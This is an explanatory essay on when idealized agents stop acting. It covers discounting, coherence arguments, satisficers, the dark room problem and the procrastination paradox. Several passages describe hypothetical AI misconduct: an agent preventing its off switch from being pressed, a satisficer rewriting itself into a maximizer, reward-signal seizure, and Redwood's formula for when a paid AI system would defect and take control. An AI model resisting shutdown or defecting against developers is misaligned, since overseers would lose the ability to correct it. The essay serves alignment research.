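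A third possibility is that the process ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, whatever the robot does. The expected value of φ at the end is then

(1 − γ) [φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

This is a constant times the earlier discounted sum of rewards, so the robot again parks at the dock if γ is below 1/2 and patrols if it is above 1/2. An agent that cares only about the final state can therefore stay active for as long as it exists, because any moment might be the last.

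### The cliff example

A running total with a fixed discount factor also excludes some preferences that seem reasonable. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying forever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100.

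Pitis also assigns values to four plans that end on the low path. Jumping down immediately is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path, where it takes two jumps. Waiting one step first reduces these values to 70 and 60.

Suppose an MDP with one state per path has to match the values of these four plans. The reward for each step must then be 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path. The middle reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1, so staying on the middle path forever must be worth more than staying on the high path forever. With γ = 0.9, the two values are −20 and −30. Pitis, however, valued staying on the middle path at 0 and staying on the high path at 50.

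Letting the discount factor vary from move to move solves the problem:

| Move | Reward if γ is always 0.9 | Reward if the factor varies | Varying factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | −2 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Stay on the high path | −3 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | −2 | 0.9 |

Both versions send the agent down to the low path as fast as possible. Pitis proves more generally that for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function gives the same optimal policy and optimal values as the original preferences. The errors affect only plans the agent would reject, but they start to matter if the world changes. If a fence closed off the low path, an agent on the high path should stay there, but one with the fixed-discount rewards would jump to the middle path and remain on it.

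The earlier argument that an agent should hold the best state on a cycle if it can also fails when the discount factor varies. Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 and state B gives 0.8, and the agent can stay in either. Staying multiplies the value of the future by 0.5, while moving multiplies it by 0.9. Holding A is worth 2, but alternating between A and B, starting in A, is worth about 9.05. The preferences are still memoryless, so some optimal policy depends only on the present state, but that policy switches between A and B forever.

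Pitis allows factors above 1, provided that the distant future eventually stops mattering. In one variant of the cliff world, staying on the high path has a factor of 1.2, but half the time the agent slides to the middle path. The best plan is to keep trying to stay high and to jump to the low path after a fall, which is worth 182.5. An agent following this plan is certain to fall eventually, after two steps on average.

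### Every behaviour maximizes some utility

If utility can be any function of the whole trajectory, optimality alone doesn't restrict behaviour, because every policy is optimal for some utility function. For any given policy, one such function assigns 1 to every trajectory in which all the actions are the ones the policy would choose, and 0 to every other trajectory. An agent that follows the policy is sure to get 1, and no agent can get more. Daniel Dewey gave a construction of this kind in 2011.

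Endless twitching and switching off immediately are therefore each optimal for some utility function. The robot could also stay at the dock for one step, return to the start, stay for two steps, return, stay for three, and so on, without ever repeating itself. Such a pattern can be the only optimal behaviour when utility is over histories, whereas with a fixed discount factor and rewards that depend only on the present state and action, it could at best tie with a simpler plan.

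Running totals are almost as permissive if rewards can depend on actions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a designer can make any deterministic policy based on the present state optimal by giving a reward of +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. As in the maze, this can fail if the reward is 0 after the end, because a robot that is meant to switch off might do better by staying on to collect more rewards of +1. The designer therefore has to keep giving +1 per step in the off state.

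This construction is central to a debate about *coherence arguments*, which hold that an agent wastes resources unless it acts like a utility maximizer. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a diner repeatedly pays a cent to exchange a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to change back. This wastes two cents a round only if we assume that the diner cares about the final state, meaning which pizza they end up eating. Byrnes points out that the diner may enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, in which case the same payments buy cheap entertainment.

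Rohin Shah used this point in 2018 to argue that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) restates the argument with a creature that only twitches, then argues against Shah's conclusion. The construction shows that maximizing expected utility doesn't by itself imply that an agent will settle down, never stop or gather resources. Predictions based on a particular utility function, or a restricted class of them, could still be sound. For example, if we know that an agent values only the number of paperclips in existence, we can rule out twitching as its best plan.

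The construction also cannot predict behaviour, because we need to know the behaviour before we can write down the utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* observes that every object perfectly maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to all others. It argues that if modelling something as a maximizer is useful, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model. This seems right to me as a description of ordinary practice, but it doesn't tell us which agents such a model will fit.

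### Do preferences about trajectories make an agent less driven?

Byrnes applied the distinction to *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people switch it off or change its goals. An agent that cares only about the distant future treats everything before then as a means, including people's ability to switch it off. Byrnes therefore proposed an agent that scores each plan both on how many paperclips will eventually exist and on whether "the humans will remain in control". The second score depends on what happens throughout the plan, not on a future state. If a plan took control away from people and gave it back later, the final state would be acceptable, but people would not have remained in control throughout.

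Critics replied that preferences about trajectories are still preferences about consequences in the physical world, and that they can make an agent more inclined to keep its options open. In a small example, a device has four lamps, all dark. It first chooses whether to switch off or stay on, and then presses one of four buttons at each of three further steps. Each press flips one lamp if the device is on and has no effect if it is off. The question is how often switching off is best when each possible outcome has a random utility, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

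| What utility depends on | Outcomes after switching off | Outcomes after staying on | Chance that switching off is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 8 | 1 in 9 |
| The sequence of observations | 1 | 64 | 1 in 65 |
| The sequence of actions and observations | 64 | 64 | 1 in 2 |

Staying on gives access to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences of lamp patterns but only eight final patterns, so utility over observed histories favours staying on much more strongly than utility over final states. If the actions count too, this advantage disappears, because button presses can vary as much when the device is off and they do nothing as when it is on. The critics are therefore right about preferences over what happens in the world. Byrnes had in mind a broader class that includes preferences about the agent's own conduct, and changed the post's wording from "preferences over trajectories" to "other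 kinds of preferences". However, the calculation applies to utilities drawn at random, which is not how designers choose goals.

Another objection was that whether a machine can be switched off depends on what would happen if someone tried. Suppose an agent's utility is high whenever someone presses the off switch and the agent shuts down, or neither happens. The agent can satisfy this preference by preventing anyone from pressing the switch. Ranking actual trajectories may therefore miss part of what people want. A later proposal gives the agent preferences only between trajectories of equal length.

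Whether a preference is about states or histories also depends on what the state contains. An agent that cares about what a logbook will record at some future date has a preference about a future state, and it may forge the entries if it can. But if the log is complete and impossible to alter, the agent has to care about the events themselves, as if its utility were defined over histories. Similarly, a state-based model can represent a goal that the agent must achieve only once if the state records whether it has done so.

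In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes listed consequentialist preferences among three apparent points of disagreement with Yudkowsky. Critics replied that Yudkowsky's utilities cover the whole course of the world, not just its distant future. They also wanted the alternative written as a utility function. A preference such as "people stay in control" may be possible in principle but so complicated that training is unlikely to produce it, or it may have a loophole that appears only once someone states it exactly.

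Others predict goal-directed agents without relying on coherence. Developers who grade an AI system on later outcomes will tend to select against behaviour that runs in circles. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) describes a sealed box that people open much later to find huge intellectual progress inside. It argues that such a box would need either to contain ruthlessly consequentialist agents from the start or to create them along the way. These are claims about training and selection, so evidence about how developers build systems could count against them. Developers can also reward conduct as well as outcomes. For example, a trading program could receive 1 for copying a profit-maximizing trader when that trader's choice is legal, and for making no trade when it isn't.

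Instrumental convergence is the broader thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI systems will disempower humanity. The lamp device illustrates one difficulty for such defences, because its chance of preferring to stay on ranges from 1 in 2 to 64 in 65 even though its buttons, lamps and off switch are the same in every case.

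## Goals that can be completed

Bostrom's case for unlimited resource gathering seems strongest for goals where more is always better. But many goals can be completed. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips gains nothing from making a 33rd. We can start with a perfectly informed agent, which knows for certain what it has achieved and what each action will do.

A *satiable goal* is one that an agent can achieve in full. Suppose utility is 1 if 32 paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. Once the agent has made them, every plan that leaves them intact has a utility of 1, so it is equally optimal for the agent to rest, switch itself off or build something unrelated. The agent has no reason to keep acting or to stop, although even a tiny penalty for acting would break the tie in favour of rest.

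A *bounded utility* has an upper limit, which the agent may approach without ever reaching. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example n/(n + 1), where n is the number of paperclips. The first paperclip adds 0.5 and the hundredth about 0.0001, but every one adds something. If making paperclips has no downside, even a perfectly informed agent keeps making them forever. If making each one also subtracts 0.0001 from utility, the agent stops at 99. And if the agent received its utility only after stopping, and waiting did not reduce it, it could always do better by making one more paperclip first, so no plan would be best.

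A *set point* is a value that an agent tries to keep constant, such as a room temperature of 20°C. The goal stays met only until something disturbs that value. A perfectly informed agent rests if it knows that no disturbance is coming, and otherwise acts for as long as disturbances continue.

*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any option above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. It is a rule for choosing, so an agent can use it with any utility function. A satisficer that has passed its threshold may stop, but it may also do anything else that keeps it above the threshold.

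### Residual doubt

Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps acting because real agents are never perfectly informed. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarizes a later version of the example in which the goal is to make ten paperclips. Bostrom uses the term *infrastructure profusion* for the danger that an AI system converts most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense.

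Recounting the paperclips would not by itself help the agent. On average, new evidence does not change a rational agent's estimated probability of success, because the possible increases and decreases balance out. A check raises expected utility only if the agent can fix the problems it finds, as it can in Bostrom's example.

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded. Each check, including any repair, halves the remaining doubt.

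| Checks made | Remaining doubt | Gain from the latest check | Expected utility if each check costs 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 0.99000 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.99490 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.99730 |
| 5 | 0.031% | 0.00031 | 0.99919 |
| 6 | 0.016% | 0.00016 | 0.99924 |
| 7 | 0.008% | 0.00008 | 0.99922 |

If there is no penalty for checking, the agent never stops, because each check adds some value and the doubt never reaches zero. With a penalty of 0.0001 per check, the agent stops after six, because the seventh would add less than the penalty takes away.

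If the initial doubt is d and each check costs c, the number of worthwhile checks is log₂(d/c), rounded down. Halving the cost adds only one check, and even at a cost of one ten-billionth the agent stops after 26. The argument for endless checking therefore depends almost entirely on Bostrom's condition that there is "no relevant cost".

Bostrom does give a reason to think that the effort needed to keep acting might become negligible. An agent that can build self-reproducing space probes only has to build the first successful one, and acquiring further resources then takes less and less effort. In the example, if the effort of the first check subtracted 0.001 from the agent's utility, and that amount halved with each later check, every check would still add five times as much utility as its effort subtracted, and the agent would never stop.

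The drawbacks of further checking also have to matter to the agent, or they won't make it stop. People stop checking that the front door is locked partly because they have other things to do. An agent with a single goal has no other use for its time or electricity, and it ignores the harm its checks do to others unless its utility function includes that harm.

Bostrom also allows that agents without cheap technology, or with rivals of similar power, may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the investment. Agents may even discard abilities they no longer need. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

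Repeating one test also has limited value. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent's camera has a hidden fault, looking again through it can't reduce the doubt below that level. The agent would need a different instrument, and then perhaps a way to test that instrument. An agent that loses nothing by checking is therefore more likely to seek new equipment than to recount endlessly. An agent that had seized its own reward signal and held it at the maximum could have similar doubts about the signal's security.

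### Costs, deadlines and limits

The obvious remedy is to penalize each action, but the designer has to choose the size of the penalty carefully. In the example, a penalty above 0.005 per check would prevent even the first check, and if the penalties for making the paperclips totaled more than 1, the agent would never begin.

The penalty for acting must also cover everything the agent sets in motion. If it applies only to the agent's own motors, the agent can build a second machine to do the checking. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes a fixed energy budget that would "(somehow)" include all activity under the AI system's control, but doubts that it would achieve much safety. Another suggests limits on computation and on the area the system may touch. A third replies that Bostrom discusses very similar ideas at length and concludes that constraining such a system would still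 be extremely difficult.

Discounting the future shrinks distant costs as well as distant gains, as Bostrom points out, so it does not have the same effect as a cost. At today's value, a probe launched in 100 million years would bring in almost nothing, but launching it would also cost almost nothing. If the launch will be worthwhile when the time comes, an agent with a constant discount factor already plans to make it.

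A deadline works better. Suppose utility depends only on whether the 32 paperclips exist at a certain time, and a testing machine makes one check per hour. With T hours left, the agent can make T checks. If it spends the first hour building a second machine, it can make 2(T − 1), which is more if T is greater than 2. With a day left, expanding nearly doubles the number of checks. With two hours left it gains nothing, and with one hour left it would leave no time for checks. *Superintelligence 12* similarly suggests that short time horizons and easily fulfilled goals make long-term investment less attractive than direct work on the task. Once the deadline passes, however, the agent is in the same position as a perfectly informed agent with a satiable goal. Its actions no longer affect its utility, so it has no reason to prefer working or resting.

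### Satisficers and maximizers

Another suggestion is to let the agent treat 95% certainty as good enough, which is a form of satisficing. Armstrong describes a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold is an expected utility of 9. It meets this threshold once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, and then it doesn't need to recount them or make more.

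Armstrong objects that a satisficer can pass the threshold by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer can generally be expected to produce at least as much utility, because a satisficer sometimes passes over the action with the highest expected utility. If the satisficer has any plan that reaches 9, it can also reach 9 by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self. For a system that can rewrite its own code, this could be simpler than working out the details of the plan.

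A commenter constructed a case in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 expected paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself before the toss to meet the threshold.

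She wouldn't need to if she chose a complete strategy in advance and stuck to it, because the strategy could include refusing the 9. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. The two still differ when several strategies pass the threshold, since the satisficer can then use another rule to choose among them.

Other commenters objected to the definition. Armstrong's satisficer applies its threshold to the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. If utility stops rising at nine paperclips, the same gamble has almost no expected utility. An agent with this capped utility would have good reason not to hand control to a paperclip maximizer, which might take the gamble. But Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a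 maximizer with a bounded utility, and that it would keep checking whether it really has nine paperclips.

One critic also proposed a target band, with a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. Becoming a paperclip maximizer would push the expected number out of the band, so the agent has a reason not to become one. Unlike the capped utility, the band also removes the motive for endless checking, because greater certainty adds no utility once the expected number is inside the band. However, the agent can satisfy the rule by controlling what it expects. Armstrong considered a satisficer that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold in future, and concluded that it would blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the required level, so that no bad news could lower its expectation.

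Armstrong's argument shows that a threshold leaves many actions equally acceptable, including some very destructive ones. A designer who wants the agent to rest therefore has to add something that favours resting, such as a small penalty for acting. The argument doesn't show that satisficers will usually become maximizers, because most satisficers can rewrite themselves but, unlike Sally, don't have to.

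A *quantilizer* chooses among acceptable actions by picking at random from, say, the best tenth of a set of ordinary actions. In a discussion published by Forethought, one participant compares quantilizers with AI systems that are risk-averse because they value each additional unit of resources less. Unlike quantilizers, those systems still maximize expected utility. The participant considers how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

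### The dark room problem

Armstrong's self-blinding satisficer resembles a puzzle about Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, a theory of the brain which holds that living things act to minimize surprise, meaning the improbability of what they sense. If s is a sensation and m is the organism's model of the world, the surprise is −log p(s | m). Free energy is an upper limit on surprise that the organism can estimate. Critics objected that an agent that minimized surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there for good, because nothing is more predictable, but animals play and explore.

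*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that organisms minimize H(s | m), the average surprise given the agent's model. He says the objection confuses this with H(s), the variability of the sensations themselves, which is lowest in the dark room.

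Suppose an animal's model assigns light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1 at every moment. Using base-2 logarithms, the surprise is 0.15 bits for light and 3.32 bits for darkness. A permanently dark room never varies, but the animal's surprise there is always 3.32 bits. Outside, where it is light nine-tenths of the time, its surprise averages only 0.47 bits, so it should leave the room. A cave animal whose model assigns darkness a probability of 0.99 has a surprise of just 0.01 bits in the same room and should stay. Friston and colleagues note that animals adapted to caves exist.

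The answer is incomplete, because in the same example a room that was always *bright* would give the first animal only 0.15 bits, less than the varied world outside. To rule out every unchanging room, the model has to predict change itself. Friston says it does, because evolution has selected models through exposure to a changing world.

The information theorist Thornton objects that almost any behaviour can count as reducing surprise if the model can be chosen freely. He imagines robots with cameras in a football stadium that all detect a patch of pink. One has a model in which images consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another has a model in which plain colour is improbable, so it wanders until it finds a tartan flag. A third identifies the patch as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that only one model has the lowest free energy in a given environment, and that natural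 selection or a designer would favour it. The philosopher Clark doubts that the theory determines what the robots' job is or the period over which to judge them.

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone similarly object that hunger doesn't explain why the agent leaves a dark room, because getting hungry there is quite predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". They argue that if the agent leaves because it predicts that it won't linger in dark rooms, the explanation is either false or trivially true, since a suitable self-prediction could explain any behaviour.

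### Set points in a changing world

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that some predictions resist correction. The body goes on expecting an adequate glucose level even during a famine. Because this expectation doesn't adjust to the facts, the animal can reduce its prediction error only by finding food. Such a prediction works as a set point and gives the animal a reason to leave, which it would lack if it could easily come to expect hunger instead.

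The work needed to maintain a set point depends on the surroundings. Suppose a house loses a tenth of the difference between its indoor and outdoor temperatures every hour. To keep the house at 20°C, the heater must replace 1 degree an hour when it is 10°C outside and 2 degrees an hour when it is 0°C. It can switch off when it is 20°C outside.

Good regulation therefore requires information about the disturbances. Friston and colleagues cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that "every Good Regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In the house, one could work out the outdoor temperature from the heater's output alone. An optimal regulator stops acting only when the disturbances stop, or when it can easily block them, for example with thick enough insulation. Researchers have also tested language models on regulation tasks like this one.

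Some of the disturbance to an organism comes from its own body, which keeps using up food and water. *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* argues that because this shortage always returns, an organism's goal is to sustain a process.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" that does all of this work. An intravenous drip supplies the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat controls the temperature, and other devices look after the remaining bodily functions. An agent with only bodily set points should stay there, but they doubt that a person would. Defenders of the theory could reply that people also make optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but whether a prediction is optimistic depends on what the agent wants. Sun and Firestone say that this reply covertly reintroduces desires, which the theory was supposed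 to replace with predictions.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely on exploration instead. An agent that minimizes surprise over a long future has to learn about its world, so it accepts some surprise now to predict better later. The formula for expected free energy contains a term that rewards gaining information. Sun and Firestone ask how long that future is supposed to be, and point to terminally ill patients who finally take an exciting trip.

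Curiosity of this kind can get an agent out of the room, but it won't necessarily keep the agent active forever. In a world that never changed, the agent would eventually have nothing left to learn and could settle wherever its predictions were most accurate. In a changing world, its knowledge goes out of date, so there is more to learn. Sun and Firestone seem right to me that the theory predicts very little until someone specifies what the agent expects. Given those expectations, whether the agent ever comes to rest depends largely on its surroundings.

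### Satisfying an AI system's cheap preferences

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) argues that developers should consider satiating preferences they didn't intend an AI to have but could easily satisfy, such as a desire for high scores from a grader. Redwood, an AI safety organization, adds the condition that developers haven't caught the AI undermining their control. It compares these preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can lead almost anyone to steal if there is no honest way to eat.

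The proposal includes a test to find out how much is enough. The developers take a typical task and fix a neutral outcome, such as no payment, which the system receives if they catch it misbehaving. They then look for a cheap payment S that makes the system roughly indifferent between two options:

- It receives S for certain, possibly with a bonus for doing the task well.
- It has a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, and otherwise gets the neutral outcome.

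S is worth 0.99 on a scale where the neutral outcome is worth 0 and the best cheap outcome is worth 1. Developers repeat the test on different tasks because the right payment may vary. They then pay S throughout deployment whenever the system appears to cooperate.

Redwood also works out when a satisfied system would still defect. Let q be the probability it assigns to the developers keeping their promise, and p its estimate of its chance of successfully taking control. Leaving the bonus aside, cooperating is worth 0.99q. Defecting is worth p, if success brings the best cheap outcome and failure the neutral one. A system whose unintended preferences are all cheap therefore defects only if

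p > 0.99q

It needs to be more than 99% confident of success if it trusts the developers completely, but 49.5% is enough if it thinks there is only an even chance that they will pay.

The paperclip maker with 1% doubt and the AI system with S are both 0.01 short of full utility. The paperclip maker keeps acting because another check risks nothing, whereas the AI system would have to risk the 0.99 it already expects. An agent close to full utility can keep acting or become very cautious, depending on what it could lose by acting.

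Redwood's trial with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was too small to show whether the test works. It had only two samples, and finding a point of indifference would require many choices with different payments. In each sample, the model had to answer a question about the Stamp Act and the American Revolution. It could also choose between a $50 donation to a charity, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90% chance, rather than 99%, of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In the first sample, a wording mistake made the donation at least as good as the alternative. The model chose the donation but said it wasn't confident that it had stable preferences. In the second, with the mistake corrected, it declined to choose and denied having hidden preferences of this kind. Redwood is unsure how far to take these answers at face value, partly because a summary of the model's reasoning suggested that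 it regarded such preferences as unwelcome.

The test works best for preferences that developers can satisfy separately on each task. If a system wants its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) kept permanently, developers can't honestly offer it a series of different rewards, because they will either keep the weights or not. A system may also treat an artificial lottery differently from its real chances of success, and overconfidence could lead it to defect when, under the formula, it shouldn't.

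People who commented on drafts disagreed most about whether a satisfied system would still work hard. Redwood thinks it might give up sooner, such as when its code keeps failing tests. Further training could restore the effort, but might also mean that no cheap payment would satisfy the system. But a system that no longer pursues a higher score may do better work on problems where graders are easy to mislead.

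Redwood's most serious reservation is that satisfying some of a system's preferences leaves the others in place. If 90% of a system's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, then once the 90% is satisfied, the desire for power drives what the system does, although it would still have its payments to lose. The test cannot detect ambitions that the system chooses not to reveal. Redwood doesn't expect the method to keep working for systems vastly more powerful than humanity, because they could be almost certain of success.

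## Problems in which no best plan exists

Every finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy, but there may be none if the future is unlimited and utility is not a discounted sum of rewards. When there is none, no agent can be optimal, so the question of where an optimal agent ends up has no answer.

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* quotes a simple case that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, instead of eventually going bad as fine wine normally does. If its owner lives forever, the wine will always be better after another day's wait, but an owner who always waits never drinks it.

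### Buttons that reward waiting

Suppose an agent that lives forever can press a button once. Pressing it at step t gives a reward of t, and never pressing it gives 0. Pressing one step later always gives 1 more, so for every plan there is a better one. If the agent values waiting by how large a reward it could still get, it will always wait and receive 0, the worst possible result.

An upper limit on utility doesn't guarantee that a best plan exists, just as it didn't for the paperclip maker that received its utility only after stopping. Suppose a second button gives a utility of 1 − 1/t when pressed at step t, so pressing it at step 2 gives 0.5 and pressing it at step 100 gives 0.99.

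Discounting does solve both problems. With γ = 0.9, a reward at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ times its amount.

| Step at which the agent presses | Growing button | Growing button, discounted | Bounded button | Bounded button, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.43 | 0.667 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.92 | 0.750 | 0.547 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.28 | 0.800 | 0.525 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.87 | 0.889 | 0.383 |
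| 10 | 10 | 3.87 | 0.900 | 0.349 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.70 | 0.950 | 0.128 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should press the bounded button at step 4 and the growing button at step 9 or 10. Steps 9 and 10 are equally good because waiting from 9 to 10 multiplies the reward by 10/9 and the discount by 9/10.

Discounting works only if rewards grow slowly enough. If the button gave 2ᵗ, each step of waiting would double the reward, while discounting would reduce its value by only a tenth, so the agent would again have no best time to press.

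The same problem can arise from chance. Suppose an agent starts with 1 unit and can either keep what it has or toss a coin that triples it on heads and takes everything on tails. Each toss multiplies the expected amount by 1.5. After ten tosses the expected amount is about 58, but the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding 59,049 and otherwise has nothing. An agent that always tosses again is certain to lose everything eventually. Even with γ = 0.9 and one toss per step, each toss multiplies the expected discounted value by 1.35, so tossing again always looks better than stopping.

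Choosing the moment at random doesn't produce a best plan either. An agent could press the growing button at step 2 with probability 1/2, at step 4 with probability 1/4, at step 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. It is certain to press eventually, and its expected reward is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. But using the same lottery and then waiting one extra step would always earn it 1 more.

### When a best plan must exist

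By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. For plans, *continuity* means that the distant future makes little difference to utility. For any margin, however small, there is a step after which changing the plan can't alter its utility by more than that margin. *Compactness* means that any infinite list of plans contains an infinite sublist whose plans agree with some available plan for more and more steps. If an agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, its set of plans is compact.

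The plans "press at step 1", "press at step 2" and so on converge to "never press", since for the first 999 steps, pressing at step 1,000 is the same as never pressing. Without discounting, their values rise towards 1 for the bounded button and to infinity for the growing one. Never pressing is worth 0, so utility drops suddenly in the limit. With γ = 0.9, the values fall towards 0, the value of never pressing, so there is no drop.

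In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) rely on a result that an optimal policy exists. The result holds in their setting because there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If never pressing the bounded button gave a utility of 2, utility would jump up at the end of the list, and never pressing would be the best plan.

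Compactness can fail even when the agent acts only once. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers an agent that names any whole number n and receives n dollars. If each dollar adds the same utility, no choice is best. Discounting the future can't help, because the agent receives the money immediately.

### The procrastination paradox

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the procrastination paradox in 2013. Best plans exist in this problem, but an agent that reasons in a plausible way misses them. The agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. Pressing it at any step is worth 1, and never pressing it is worth 0.

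Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, set out the argument for a machine that can rewrite its own code and so has to predict what its later versions will do. It presses the button unless it can prove that waiting is at least as good. The argument for waiting goes as follows:

1. If the agent waits, its successor at the next step will have the same code and face the same choice.
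2. The successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later.
3. Whatever the successor proves is true.
4. Someone will therefore press the button in either case, so the agent can wait.

Every successor has the same code and also waits, so no one ever presses the button.

The fault is in the third step. Suppose a formal system can reason about its own proofs, and it proves "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then already prove the statement itself. No consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true, because it would then prove the conditional for 0 = 1, and therefore prove that 0 = 1.

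An agent that reasons in standard set theory cannot take the third step, so it presses the button. But it also can't approve a harmless change to its code if the new version would still use the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the obstacle also keeps the agent from procrastinating, so fixing one problem can bring back the other.

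Critics object that the paradox is just a recursion without a base case. Each agent relies on the next to press the button, so none ever does. If there were a last step, or a limit on how often agents could defer, some agent would have to press it.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss a counter of this kind. A system T₇ trusts the proofs of a weaker system T₆, which trusts those of T₅, and so on down to T₀, which is standard set theory. An agent that starts with T₇ can justify rewriting itself only seven times. Those who take the paradox seriously reply that a self-improving machine shouldn't run out of justified rewrites. They add that people see immediately, even in an infinite problem, that waiting forever leaves the button unpressed, so a theory of good reasoning should capture this too. The reply explains why logicians want a better theory, but it gives little reason to expect a machine with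 a deadline to delay forever.

A more promising approach uses an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which trusts the next on claims that something holds at every step, such as "the machine never destroys the world". A finite number of steps can refute such a claim if it is false, but no finite wait can refute "someone will eventually press the button".

With discounting, comparisons between plans are claims of the permitted kind. The discount weights limit how much the rewards remaining after any number of steps can add, so if one plan is worse than another, a long enough finite calculation will show it. An agent can then trust its successors' comparisons through an unlimited series of rewrites.

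Using probabilities instead of proofs may remove the Löbian obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketch basic results about when agents that maximize expected utility preserve their own properties. But probabilities alone don't prevent procrastination. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed by Christiano and others fails in almost the same way. In a related model, every agent can consistently assign probability 1 to the button eventually being pressed, even though no agent ever presses it.

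### Doing without a maximum

If no plan is best, an agent can aim for one that is good enough. Meacham's rule allows any option within a tiny margin of the upper limit on expected utility. If there is no upper limit, it allows any option whose expected utility is above some very large threshold. With a margin of 0.001, the agent could press the bounded button at step 1,000 or any later step. With a threshold of a million, it could press the growing button at step 1,000,000 or any later step.

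Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If utility rises towards a limit as the lifespan gets longer, they advise the person to "pick a large number". If utility rises without limit, they think any threshold would be arbitrary. They would then only rank the choices, so that two years is better than one and three better than two.

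The *overtaking criterion* ranks plans whose rewards never end. One plan overtakes another if its running total is higher at every step from some point on. A stream of 2 per step overtakes a stream of 1 per step, although both have an infinite sum. For the robot with three destinations, the dock gives running totals of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 over the first four steps, while the patrol gives 0.4, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.8. The patrol stays ahead from the fourth step on, so it overtakes the dock.

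Unlike average reward, the criterion reflects finite losses, so an agent that collects 1 per step from the start overtakes one that wastes a thousand steps before doing the same.

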